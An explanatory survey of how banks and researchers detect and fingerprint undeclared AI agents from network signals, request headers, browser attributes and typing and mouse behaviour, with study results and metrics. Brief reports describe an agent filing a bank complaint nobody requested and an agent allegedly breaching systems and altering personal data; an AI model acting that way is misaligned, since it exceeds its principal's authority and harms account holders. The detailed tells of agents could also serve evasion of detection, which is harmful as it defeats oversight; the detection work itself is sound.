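# Identifying AI agents that do not declare themselves: fingerprinting, anomaly detection and registries

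## What has to be identified when an agent arrives without a name

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Agents now search websites, log in to accounts, write code and attack systems. Some declare what they are, but many do not, and there is no global registry where a website or a bank could look them up. Anyone dealing with an undeclared agent must infer what it is from traces such as its connection details, its movements on a page, or the text and code it produces.

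On 22 October 2026 the news outlet Axios reported that several large American banks had found third-party agents at work inside customers' accounts. In many cases, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. In another case, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks had trouble telling one agent from another, and telling an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that Axios gave no count of affected accounts and identified no confirmed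 losses.

JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refuse to let outside AI agents into customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on 13 October that outside agents would not act inside these accounts, and named Muse, a personal assistant Meta had launched the month before. Schwab's chief executive said the firm stops agents from trying to move client money ten to twenty times a week. Citi forbids third-party agents to log in or transact. All three let customers share read-only access to their account data, or are building a way to do so, according to the law firm Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking agents, though it says it has observed no unauthorised ones. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve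 money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

Under the terms in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in force since 24 November, the bank may treat requests from a customer's AI tool as the customer's own and may block particular tools. Citi, PNC and Citizens also made customers answerable for their agents in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, and JPMorgan's new agreement will do the same from January 2027. Such terms let a bank assign the loss without identifying the agent, but they don't help it decide during a session whether to allow a transfer.

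### The parts of one session

Suppose a customer gives an assistant a bank password and tells it to pay the electricity bill. The bank's server records a login and some clicks. An investigator would like to identify the model, the language model that chooses each action, down to its version. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and control loop. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes this loop in an agent that uses a browser. At each step the model receives the current state of the page and returns a command, such as a click, which the harness carries out. All of this runs on a host machine, perhaps a server in a data centre or the customer's own laptop. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, which for an assistant hosted by its maker is the maker. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here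 the customer.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The maker can switch to a newer model. A thief who has phished the password can use the same product with the same account, so only the principal changes.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make much the same distinctions. They separate the trained model, the configured agent, the process running on a particular host, and the authority that a principal has delegated, and they warn that conflating these leads to mismatched solutions. For example, a certificate for the running process shows that a trusted process is making the request but does not guarantee what that process will do next. The bill-paying session has no record of delegated authority. The password carries all of the customer's powers, and the bank cannot tell from it that the customer only wanted one bill paid.

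### Six questions that need separate answers

An observer can ask whether the visitor is an agent at all, which product it is, which model drives it, whether it is the same agent that came before, who it belongs to, and whether it is behaving abnormally. These questions are easy to confuse but require different evidence, and a bank can be sure of one answer while having no evidence for another.

Accounts conflict on whether banks can tell that a visitor is an agent. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Hunton's lawyers, however, call such an agent indistinguishable from the customer. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would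 distinguish them from him, as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports. Both sides are probably partly right, since banks catch some agents but cannot count the ones they miss. Morgan Stanley says it has observed no unauthorised agents, which could mean either that there were none or that its systems could not detect them.

The same caution applies to the best figures available, which come from Oscilar, a company that sells agent detection. Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* (2026) reports that Oscilar counted 198,538 agent sessions on financial and business platforms between 1 September and 22 October, of which 15% carried no identifying header or signature. The true share is presumably higher, because the count includes only sessions Oscilar detected and undeclared agents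 are the most likely to escape detection. Oscilar also found that control passed between a person and an agent in roughly one in nine of the interactive sessions it classified, so a single verdict on a whole session can be wrong for part of it.

A bank can know that it is dealing with software without knowing which software. Schwab can evidently recognise Muse, since it blocks Muse by name, but according to the official who spoke to Axios, the industry often cannot identify the specific agent.

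The product and the model also have to be identified separately. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A bank that knew an agent ran on Claude would therefore still have many candidate products. As *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes, a claim about the model may concern a model family, one version, or the model that handled a single request, and evidence for one of these does not prove the others.

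Even if the bank knows the product and model, seeing the same combination on Tuesday and Thursday could mean that one agent came twice or that two agents came once each. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a single agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous processes. A fingerprint, a set of observed features used to recognise a kind of agent without its cooperation, normally identifies the kind but not the individual.

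The bank most needs to know whose agent it is, and the fingerprint helps least with that. The customer's Muse and the phisher's Muse may look alike in every technical respect. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected to the Axios story because, he said, most of the activity came from customers' own assistants and was in no way a cyberattack. He may well be right, but a bank still has to work out whether a given session comes from a customer's agent or a phisher's. Socure, an identity-checking company, says in Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents* that existing tools identify what is making a request but not whose agent it is. Socure sells a product meant to fill that gap, but the distinction holds regardless.

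An agent with a known owner can still misbehave, and a fingerprint cannot show whether the customer intended what the agent did. In the case of the unrequested complaint, the bank might have known the product, the customer and that the customer had shared a password, without knowing that nobody had asked for the complaint. Requested behaviour can also look anomalous. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, has warned that agents could move household balances out of accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. If a customer had not touched her savings in ten years, such a transfer would depart sharply from the baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which the bank measures anomalies, but it might be exactly what she asked for. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told American Banker's conference that a bank must confirm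 the right human, the right agent, the agent's permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did.

### Why agents arrive unnamed

Much of the anonymity is a by-product of how people build agents. A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser and operating system. Many agents use an ordinary browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so they send the same generic string as millions of people. Some run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from a home internet address. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the string nor the address distinguishes such agents from humans.

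Borrowed credentials make agents even harder to identify. When an agent logs in to a bank with a customer's credentials, the bank sees the customer's login. Companies do something similar with their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another.

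Finally, declaration is voluntary. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could check. Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents. Their cut-off was the end of 2025, so Muse is not included. Signed requests carry a cryptographic signature showing who holds the signing key. This is much firmer proof than a user-agent string, but only when operators choose to use it. Meta says it is developing a signal called Poppy, with which an assistant could tell a company that it is acting for a customer. The banks' own policy discourages declaration, since operators whose agents are blocked whenever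 they identify themselves have a reason to stop identifying them.

### Watching, questioning and working backwards

What an observer can learn depends on its access to the agent. In passive observation, the observer records what the agent does without prompting it. A bank's website has this kind of access, as did the test website where Wang and colleagues recorded the typing, scrolling and mouse movements of seven agents and 56 students. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used the same kind of access to identify the model driving an agent from its actions on the page.

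Active querying means asking a model questions and comparing its replies with those of known models. The method suits someone auditing a service that sells access to a model, because the auditor can choose every input. A call centre clerk can also question a caller, but a login page offers no way to question a visitor.

Blind observation is the weakest position, because the observer sees only the effects of the agent's actions. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Spain's data protection agency announced its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent reportedly searched for weaknesses, logged in, found more weaknesses, and was able to alter personal data and reach invoices. An organisation that discovers such an intrusion afterwards has only logs and changed records to work from, because it can no longer watch or question the agent.

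### How to read a detector's results

Studies of detection and fingerprinting report results in a few standard measures. For example, a bank might test a detector on 1,000 sessions, 100 of which come from agents. The detector might flag 120 sessions, 90 of them correctly.

Suppose a site receives 100 agent sessions and 900 human sessions, and a detector flags 90 of the agent sessions and 30 of the human ones. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are agents, here 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of agent sessions that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human sessions that it flags, here 30 of 900, or about 3.3%. Precision falls as agents become rarer among visitors, even if the detector does not change.

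F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

People use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, because it stays close to the lower of the two. A useless detector that flagged all 1,000 sessions would have perfect recall and 10% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. When a classifier chooses among many products or models, researchers often compute F1 for each and average the results to get the macro F1. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on three products give a macro F1 of 0.75, even though the classifier can barely recognise the third product.

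Most detectors produce a score and leave the user to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate agents from humans without fixing that threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent session scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If three agent sessions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human sessions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the threshold the user picks.

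All of these numbers depend on which agents were in the test. In a closed-set test, the classifier has trained on every agent that appears. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test, training on 80% of the sessions from their seven agents and the students and testing on the remaining 20%. An open-set test adds agents that the classifier has never seen and should mark as unknown. Suppose a classifier trained on products A, B and C correctly identifies 285 of 300 test sessions, or 95%. If the test adds 100 sessions from a new product D, a classifier that can answer only A, B or C gets all of them wrong, and its accuracy drops to 285 of 400, about 71%. If it can also answer "unknown", it might catch 80 of the 100 sessions from D but reject 15 sessions it used to identify correctly, which would bring its accuracy to 350 of 400, or 87.5%.

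The banks faced the open-set problem. Muse came out in September 2026, so a classifier that finished training in August would have had no label for it.

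## Collecting evidence from the connection and the request headers

When the bill-paying agent opens the bank's login page, the bank's server receives evidence about it before the agent clicks anything. The agent's software has to connect, agree on encryption and ask for the page, and programs differ in how they do each of these. The bank can collect this evidence with almost no effort, but most of it concerns the browser and the machine rather than the agent.

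### One visit, step by step

A server first receives the visitor's internet address. A lookup service can show which network owns the address and whether it belongs to a data centre, where few people browse. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested this method on ten websites they had set up, using 1,383 usable visits from their own manual browsing and from 12 automated tools, six of them agents. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, always arrived through one network, and the lookup service recognised 88% of its addresses as data-centre addresses. The hosted versions of the agents Browser Use and Skyvern arrived through 35 and 34 networks, mostly from what looked like home connections, and the service recognised only 1–2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses. Agents running on the researchers' own computers had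 the same address as the researchers.

Next, the two sides set up encryption with a protocol called TLS. The visitor's software opens with an unencrypted message, the ClientHello, which lists the TLS versions, encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that it supports. JA3, a method published by Salesforce, hashes the version, cipher suites, extensions and elliptic-curve settings into a short code. Chrome now shuffles its TLS extensions for each connection, so its JA3 code keeps changing. JA4, a newer method, sorts the lists before hashing them, which keeps the code stable.

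The first part of a JA4 code is readable. In a code that Fayolle and colleagues recorded from a person using Chrome, this part is "t13d1516h2", which stands for a TCP connection, TLS 1.3, a named domain, 15 cipher suites, 16 extensions and an offer to use HTTP/2. Two short hashes follow, one of the cipher suites and one of the extensions and signature methods.

HTTP/2 is a version of the web's request protocol that carries many requests over one connection. The visitor's software first sends its settings, such as how much data it will accept at once, and may attach priority weights to its requests. Each request contains four required fields (method, scheme, domain and path), and their order varies between programs. Researchers at the content-delivery company Akamai showed in 2017 that these details can also be used to fingerprint a client.

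The request headers include the user-agent string. Chrome also sends client hints, which give the browser's brand and version separately, and Accept-Language, which gives the user's preferred languages. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of detecting bots from TLS data, treats a missing Accept-Language header as a strong sign of a script. Sec-Fetch headers show, for example, whether the browser wants a page or an image, and whether the request came from another page. Anyone can change a single header, so it is more useful to check whether the headers agree with one another and with the connection. For example, a browser loads an embedded image because a page contains it, so it would never label that request as coming from no page.

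The server can also time the requests. Many agents wait for their model before each step, which produces bursts of requests with pauses between them. The server needs a fair number of requests to detect this pattern.

### Why many programs share one hash

A JA3 or JA4 code reflects the software that opened the connection, and agents rarely use their own. Many run on Chromium, which uses the BoringSSL library for TLS. An agent that uses the same browser in the same way as a person therefore sends the same ClientHello.

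Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 JA4 codes. People using Chrome produced three of them. Claude's Chrome extension, the locally run version of Browser Use and the open-source agent OpenClaw produced only those three, apart from one OpenClaw visit that came through a Python library. One browser can also have several codes. Chrome's code changes when it connects over QUIC, a newer transport protocol, instead of TCP, and when it resumes an earlier session, which adds a TLS extension. Updates can change the code too. Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 had different codes because they differed by a single TLS extension.

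Hosted agents are easier to tell apart because their makers run them on uniform machines. ChatGPT Agent produced the same JA4 code, with 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, on all 65 recorded visits, and no other tool produced that code.

Fayolle and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the tool behind each visit. A classifier using only the address and its network reached an F1 of 0.540, and one using only the JA4 code reached 0.415. Combining the two signals raised F1 to 0.791, because the hosted agents became separable, though the local ones still overlapped with one another. F1 reached 0.993 only when the researchers added browser attributes, most of which a script in the page has to collect. If the customer's assistant runs in the customer's own Chrome, the bank will probably learn nothing from the address or the JA4 code. It might well recognise a hosted assistant, as long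 as it has seen that one before.

### The MARK study

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network signals with behaviour in a system called MARK. They built seven web pages with small tasks, such as submitting an email address or clicking a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. Six agents visited 30 times each with the same instructions. Three were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, and the others were agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running on the companies' own models. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers (Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch) each crawled the site 30 times.

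From each session the researchers calculated 9 features of timing, 36 of TLS and HTTP/2, 35 of headers, and 108 of behaviour in the page, such as mouse movement and typing. They trained a classifier made of 200 randomised decision trees. In each of 30 rounds they held back one session from every kind of visitor and trained on the other 29. These are the F1 scores:

| Visitor | Timing | TLS and HTTP/2 | Headers | Behaviour |
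|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Browser Use | 0.750 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.462 | 0.439 | 1.000 |
| Claude | 0.903 | 0.484 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| Gemini | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Skyvern | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| People | 0.542 | 0.966 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| All visitors | 0.852 | 0.744 | 0.790 | 1.000 |

The last row includes the crawlers, which the classifier identified almost perfectly from timing, TLS or headers. They have no behaviour score because they don't run the page's scripts. With all the features together, the classifier labelled every session correctly.

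The classifier scored zero for Gemini because it never recognised a Gemini session from its TLS data or headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT sent nearly identical ClientHello messages and HTTP/2 settings. All three named headless Chrome, a browser without a visible window, in their client hints and left out Accept-Language. Timing distinguished the agents much better, since Claude worked quickly and evenly, Gemini slowly and evenly, and ChatGPT in bursts with long pauses.

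Browser Use looked more human than these three in that it always sent Accept-Language and did not mention headless Chrome in its client hints. But 89% of its requests carried Sec-Fetch values that no real browser would combine, and its user-agent string usually named headless Chrome anyway. AutoGen's headers also conflicted, with the client hints naming headless Chrome in 93% of its requests and the user-agent string most often naming Microsoft Edge. Skyvern's headers came closest to a person's, but about 13% of its connections sent the four HTTP/2 fields in an order that no other agent used. Kang and colleagues suspect that a program other than the browser made those requests.

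One of their findings looks doubtful. Real browsers send headers in a fixed order, yet every agent used a new order for almost every page it opened (209 out of 210 for Browser Use). The researchers suggest that agents rearrange headers as part of their reasoning. But the browser or the harness writes the headers, not the model, and a logging fault on the server could produce the same variety.

A website that wants to stop an agent can't wait for a complete session, so Kang and colleagues repeated the test with only the opening requests. After three requests, the combined features reached a macro F1 of just over 0.60. Most of that early performance came from TLS and header features, while timing alone stayed around 0.30 and behaviour caught up later. A score of 0.60 might justify an extra check but would be a poor reason to lock someone out of an account. A live site built like theirs would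 get the behaviour data even later, because the page's script normally sends its records only when the visitor leaves or hides the page.

### What the perfect score leaves open

The TLS feature that best separated the agents was the order of the cipher suites. Browser Use and Skyvern listed AES ciphers first, and the other four listed a cipher called ChaCha20 first. Chromium chooses between these orders according to whether the machine's processor speeds up AES, as Kang and colleagues themselves point out. The classifier may therefore have learned which machine each agent ran on. If someone moved Skyvern to different hardware, this part of its fingerprint could change without any change to Skyvern. (JA4 sorts the cipher suites, so it would miss the difference altogether.)

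The second distinctive feature of Browser Use is open to a similar doubt. Its third request had a priority weight of 220, while the other agents' had 256. The researchers attribute this to a different build of Chrome or an operating system setting. But Chrome also gives different weights to different kinds of resource, so the difference might reflect what Browser Use fetched third.

The human sessions have the same weakness, because all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop over Wi-Fi. This sensibly kept their addresses out of the logs, but it means that the high TLS and header scores for people, 0.966 and 0.952, come from recognising one computer. A bank's customers use iPhones, old Windows machines and office networks, and the study can't show whether the classifier would identify them as human.

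Behaviour depends less on the machine, but it does depend on the site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in every run, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the mouse. The classifier's features include which pages a session visited, so it could rely on habits that would never show up on a login page.

The test also provides little evidence of how well the method would identify future agents. For each held-back session, the training data included 29 others from the same agent, model and instructions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold out later versions or different configurations, and that accuracy may decline as agents change. The test was also closed-set, with no "unknown" label for a new product.

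Kang and colleagues tried to check whether they were recognising agents or only the places where the agents ran. They removed the features most likely to reveal the source, including the JA3 and JA4 hashes, the counts of cipher suites and extensions, the variety of source addresses, the order of the headers, and everything derived from the user-agent string or client hints. This cut the TLS features from 36 to 21, but F1 for that layer fell only from 0.744 to 0.711. F1 for headers fell from 0.790 to 0.741.

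The classifier did not depend only on hashes and browser names, but the check that removed features doesn't show whether it recognised the agent or the hardware. The list of removed features includes neither the cipher order nor the priority weight. With both apparently still available, Browser Use scored 0.935 on TLS and Skyvern 0.967. The classifier with all the features kept its perfect score, but it was bound to, because behaviour alone already scored 1.000. Separating the agent from the machine would require running each agent on several machines and several agents on the same machine.

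Fayolle and colleagues ran their local agents and the human sessions on the same two Linux computers, and the local agents' TLS codes no longer distinguished them from people using Chrome. This suggests that some of MARK's success with TLS came from the hardware. The study is no better a sample of real customers, though, because its human visits also came from only two machines.

The two studies also disagree about ChatGPT. Fayolle and colleagues found its agent and Skyvern the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT's agent had its own TLS code and sent headers containing a cryptographic signature. In MARK it was nearly indistinguishable from Claude and Gemini, and Kang and colleagues, who recorded no unusual headers from it, infer that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers supplied the browser. Anthropic's and Google's computer-use interfaces return clicks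 and keystrokes for the developer's browser to carry out, so three agents in one test environment would look alike on the network. The two teams also tested ChatGPT months apart and probably in different set-ups. Either way, a fingerprint labelled "ChatGPT" can match one way of running ChatGPT and miss another.

### What an observer on the network can infer

The bank is at one end of the connection and can read the headers. An internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi is in between and sees only the times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets. If the customer uses a hosted assistant, the assistant's visits to the bank leave from its maker's servers, and the customer's network carries only the conversation between customer and assistant. An observer on that network may be able to learn which agent the customer is using, but not that it is logging in to a bank.

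Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a system called AgentPrint to do this. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish in OpenAI's store, considering only those that used a tool or outside service. For each one they wrote 150 prompts meant to trigger its special functions, partly by asking the GPT what it could do. They used scripts to run the conversations in a browser and recorded the packets. After discarding short, generic exchanges, they had 7,311 recordings from the 50 GPTs, plus 428 from 166 others that served as unknowns.

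AgentPrint divides each traffic recording into 1,800 time slices and, for each slice, counts the packets and adds up the bytes in each direction. A neural network learns to match the resulting grid to a GPT. This is possible because different tools produce different traffic patterns. Image generation shows up as a short text, a wait and then a large download, while a literature search shows up as a quick call to an outside service followed by a steady stream of text.

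AgentPrint reached a macro F1 of 0.866 on the 50 known GPTs and 0.848 with unknown GPTs mixed in. These scores are based on everything the browser loaded, including material from other companies' sites. When the observer could see only the traffic with OpenAI, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise what a GPT was doing, such as generating an image or calling an outside service. They report its F1 as 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

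The small drop with unknown GPTs is encouraging, but they made up only about 5% of the recordings and would be far more common on a real network. AgentPrint also assumes that the observer can tell when a conversation starts and that the person uses one agent at a time.

Zhang and colleagues then asked what a person's choice of agents reveals about that person, which they present as a privacy risk. They matched GPTs to work activities in a US government database of 923 occupations and grouped the occupations into 12 categories. For simulated users in 551 occupations where language models are most useful, AgentPrint's top three predictions included the right category 73.9% of the time. The figure was 58.9% over all 923 occupations and 69.1% for 49 real people.

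These results are weaker than they look. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49 real people, so always guessing those three categories would have been right 67% of the time. The top single guess is better evidence, because it was right 46% of the time, while always guessing "manager" would have been right 27% of the time. The researchers also did not record these participants' traffic. Participants ranked the GPTs they would probably use at work, and the researchers added identification errors at the rate they had measured earlier. For the simulated users, language models generated an imaginary working day and picked suitable GPTs, and another language model matched GPTs to types of work. Some of the agreement may reflect assumptions that the models share.

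AgentPrint's data also come from GPTs that were popular in 2024. In the newest comparable work, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the models). The signal lay mostly in bursts (runs of packets in one direction). Two models built on the same base were still easy to distinguish. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

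They also recorded 2,838 runs in which small teams of agents worked together, and tried to infer which of ten kinds of task each team was doing. The best accuracy was 90.7%. In one comparison, a classifier scored 83% when the agents in the test were organised like those in the training data and 52% when they were not, for example when it had trained on agents that all talked to each other and was tested on a team with a central planner. Random guessing would give 10%, so the classifier could still infer the task to some extent, but it had partly learned how the teams were organised.

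These tests were closed-set and used fairly small open models on the researchers' own server. Commercial services run much larger models on shared hardware, and some already group and pad their packets to obscure these patterns. *A Large-Scale Benchmark* shows that the signal exists, but its accuracy figures may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) uses agents as stand-ins for people. The researchers had agents browse real websites as 15 different personas to test whether encrypted traffic reveals what sort of person is browsing. This avoids recruiting large numbers of volunteers, but it can only show that simulated personas can be told apart.

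An employer could use these methods to find out which agents its staff are running, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, notes that they require a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it does not identify the program or person that produced the traffic. An employer that controls the computers can monitor the programs directly instead. For instance, *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule that flags any process that looks up the address of a language-model service and then opens a command line.

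## Telling agents from people and one product from another

A bank can't monitor the programs on its customers' computers, but it can add a script to its own web pages that runs in the visitor's browser and reports back. The script can read browser attributes, such as fonts and screen size, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. These records matter most when an assistant works inside the customer's own browser, where network signals are little help.

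### How a script turns actions into features

A browser generates an event whenever something happens on a page. Pressing a key produces a keydown event, and releasing it produces a keyup. Moving the pointer produces a series of mousemove events, and a click adds a mousedown and a mouseup. Scrolling, pasting and filling in a form field have their own events. The script records the type and time of each event and sends the log to the server.

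A classifier needs the same list of numbers for every visitor, so researchers summarise the log as features. Suppose someone types "AI" into a field, pressing A at 0 milliseconds, releasing it at 97, pressing I at 217 and releasing it at 314. The hold latency, the time each key stays down, is 97 ms. The inter-key latency, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, is 120 ms. Both are close to the averages for people in FP-Agent, an experiment by Wang and colleagues. One of the agents they tested would have finished the word in about 32 ms.

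Wang and colleagues calculated 50 such features, including the mean, median and spread of the typing delays, the length and duration of scrolls, and the curvature of mouse paths. They entered −1 when a session had no data for a feature, for example because nobody typed. A classifier can therefore learn from missing data that a visitor who fills in a form without pressing a key is probably software.

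### The FP-Agent experiment

The researchers built a website with three tasks. Visitors booked a flight through a form with date pickers and menus, searched a shop for cheap keyboards and put three in the cart, or read a forum thread about chatbots and posted a summary. The researchers gave each visitor a separate copy of the site at a random address, so they knew who had produced each record.

Five of the seven agents ran on the researchers' computers: the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus ran on remote machines. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided equally among the tasks. The 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own machines. That should have produced 504 human sessions, but the paper lists 546 without explaining the difference.

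For the browser's attributes, the researchers used an open-source library called FingerprintJS, which gave them 418 features. They then trained a classifier with XGBoost, software that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. These are the F1 scores on the 20% of sessions they held back:

| Features | Seven agents | Seven agents and people |
|---|---|---|
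| Browser attributes | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The classifier identified almost every session correctly from behaviour, but the closed-set test was easy because the training sessions came from the same pages and computers as the test sessions. If the researchers split the data by session, as their description suggests, the classifier had also trained on other sessions from most of the students in the test. A sample of 56 students is too small to show that the system would rarely flag a person by mistake.

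### Why browser attributes often identify the machine

Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser attributes when they ran on the researchers' MacBook. Atlas ran only on the Mac, so most of the training examples with those attributes came from Atlas, and the classifier mislabelled Browser Use and Claude sessions as Atlas.

The other four agents each had distinctive attributes. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Manus reported six cores, 4 GB of memory and no fonts. Skyvern reported a New York time zone and a 1920 × 1080 screen, although the MacBook was set to Los Angeles time and had a 1440 × 900 screen. Comet rendered text at an unusual size on the Mac and reported an unexpected font on Windows.

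As with JA4 codes, hosted products are easier to recognise than local agents, which mostly take on the attributes of the user's computer. None of the students shared a full set of attributes with an agent, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is because the students used their own machines. If a customer browses in Atlas and then lets its agent take over, the attributes will presumably stay the same.

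Fayolle and colleagues scored much higher when they combined browser attributes with network signals, but they tested different tools and collected different attributes, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Habits that come from the software

Wang and colleagues found that typing was among the best ways to tell the products apart. The table shows how each visitor usually entered text and, for those that pressed any keys, their average delays.

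| Visitor | How text enters a field | Key held (ms) | Gap between keys (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Paste event without any keystrokes | – | – |
| ChatGPT Agent | Ctrl+V | 66.6 | – |
| Comet | Paste event, after Ctrl+A on Windows | 3.0 | – |
| Claude | Sets the field's value directly, or types if told to | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 52.9 | 1.4 |
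| Skyvern | Sets all but the last 20 characters, then types those | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| People | Keystrokes | 97.5 | 120.4 |

People also typed far less regularly. The gap between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for every agent that typed. People often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

Most of these habits come from the harness. The model supplies the text for a field, and the harness's code determines how it is entered. Skyvern and Browser Use are open source, so Wang and colleagues could check this. Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types those 20 with 10 ms between keys, which matches the measurements. Browser Use's code holds each key down for 1 ms and waits 18 ms before the next, but the page recorded about 10 ms and 5 ms. The researchers think the browser delayed events while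 redrawing the page, then processed them in bursts. If so, the same version of Browser Use might show different timings on a slower laptop.

Some agents' habits produce extra events. A text field produces a change event when the visitor edits it and then moves on. Browser Use clears each field before it types, so it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents on the flight form. Skyvern repeatedly typed something, deleted it and typed an equivalent, possibly because it was trying several wordings from its model. Manus pressed delete before it began a field. Deleting alone is not evidence of an agent, because the students did it about as often as Manus and Skyvern.

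A user's instructions can also change the fingerprint. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it. Only Claude changed its method, switching to keystrokes less than a millisecond apart.

The way an agent scrolls depends on how it reads the page. Skyvern and Manus usually jumped straight to the target element in no measurable time. Skyvern runs on Playwright, a browser automation library that brings elements into view instantly by default. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in separate bursts, as expected of an agent that takes a screenshot, scrolls a little and takes another. Browser Use did both. The students scrolled further and for longer than most agents, though ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both.

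None of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously between clicks. When they clicked, the page recorded a single mousemove at the target, followed at once by the mousedown and mouseup. The students' pointers left a trail of positions, and the range of curvature in these trails was the classifier's second most useful feature, after whether the session contained a paste event.

### Whether agents move the mouse

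Kang and colleagues, whose MARK system combined network signals with behaviour, report mouse paths for some of the same agents. On a page with an email field and a button, the pointers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved more than 150 pixels, while Skyvern's moved the least. Kang and colleagues say the first three actually move the mouse between clicks, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues.

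Wang and colleagues looked for runs of consecutive mousemove events, ending each run at a click or after a 250 ms pause, while Kang and colleagues calculated the total length of the pointer's path. If an agent clicks the email field and then a button 160 pixels to the right, that total is 160 pixels whether the pointer jumps there or glides in a straight line through 20 positions. A pointer that only jumps can therefore produce a long path, and Kang and colleagues did not test for continuous movement. Their script also recorded at most one mousemove every 16 ms, so it would have lost most of the detail of a very fast glide.

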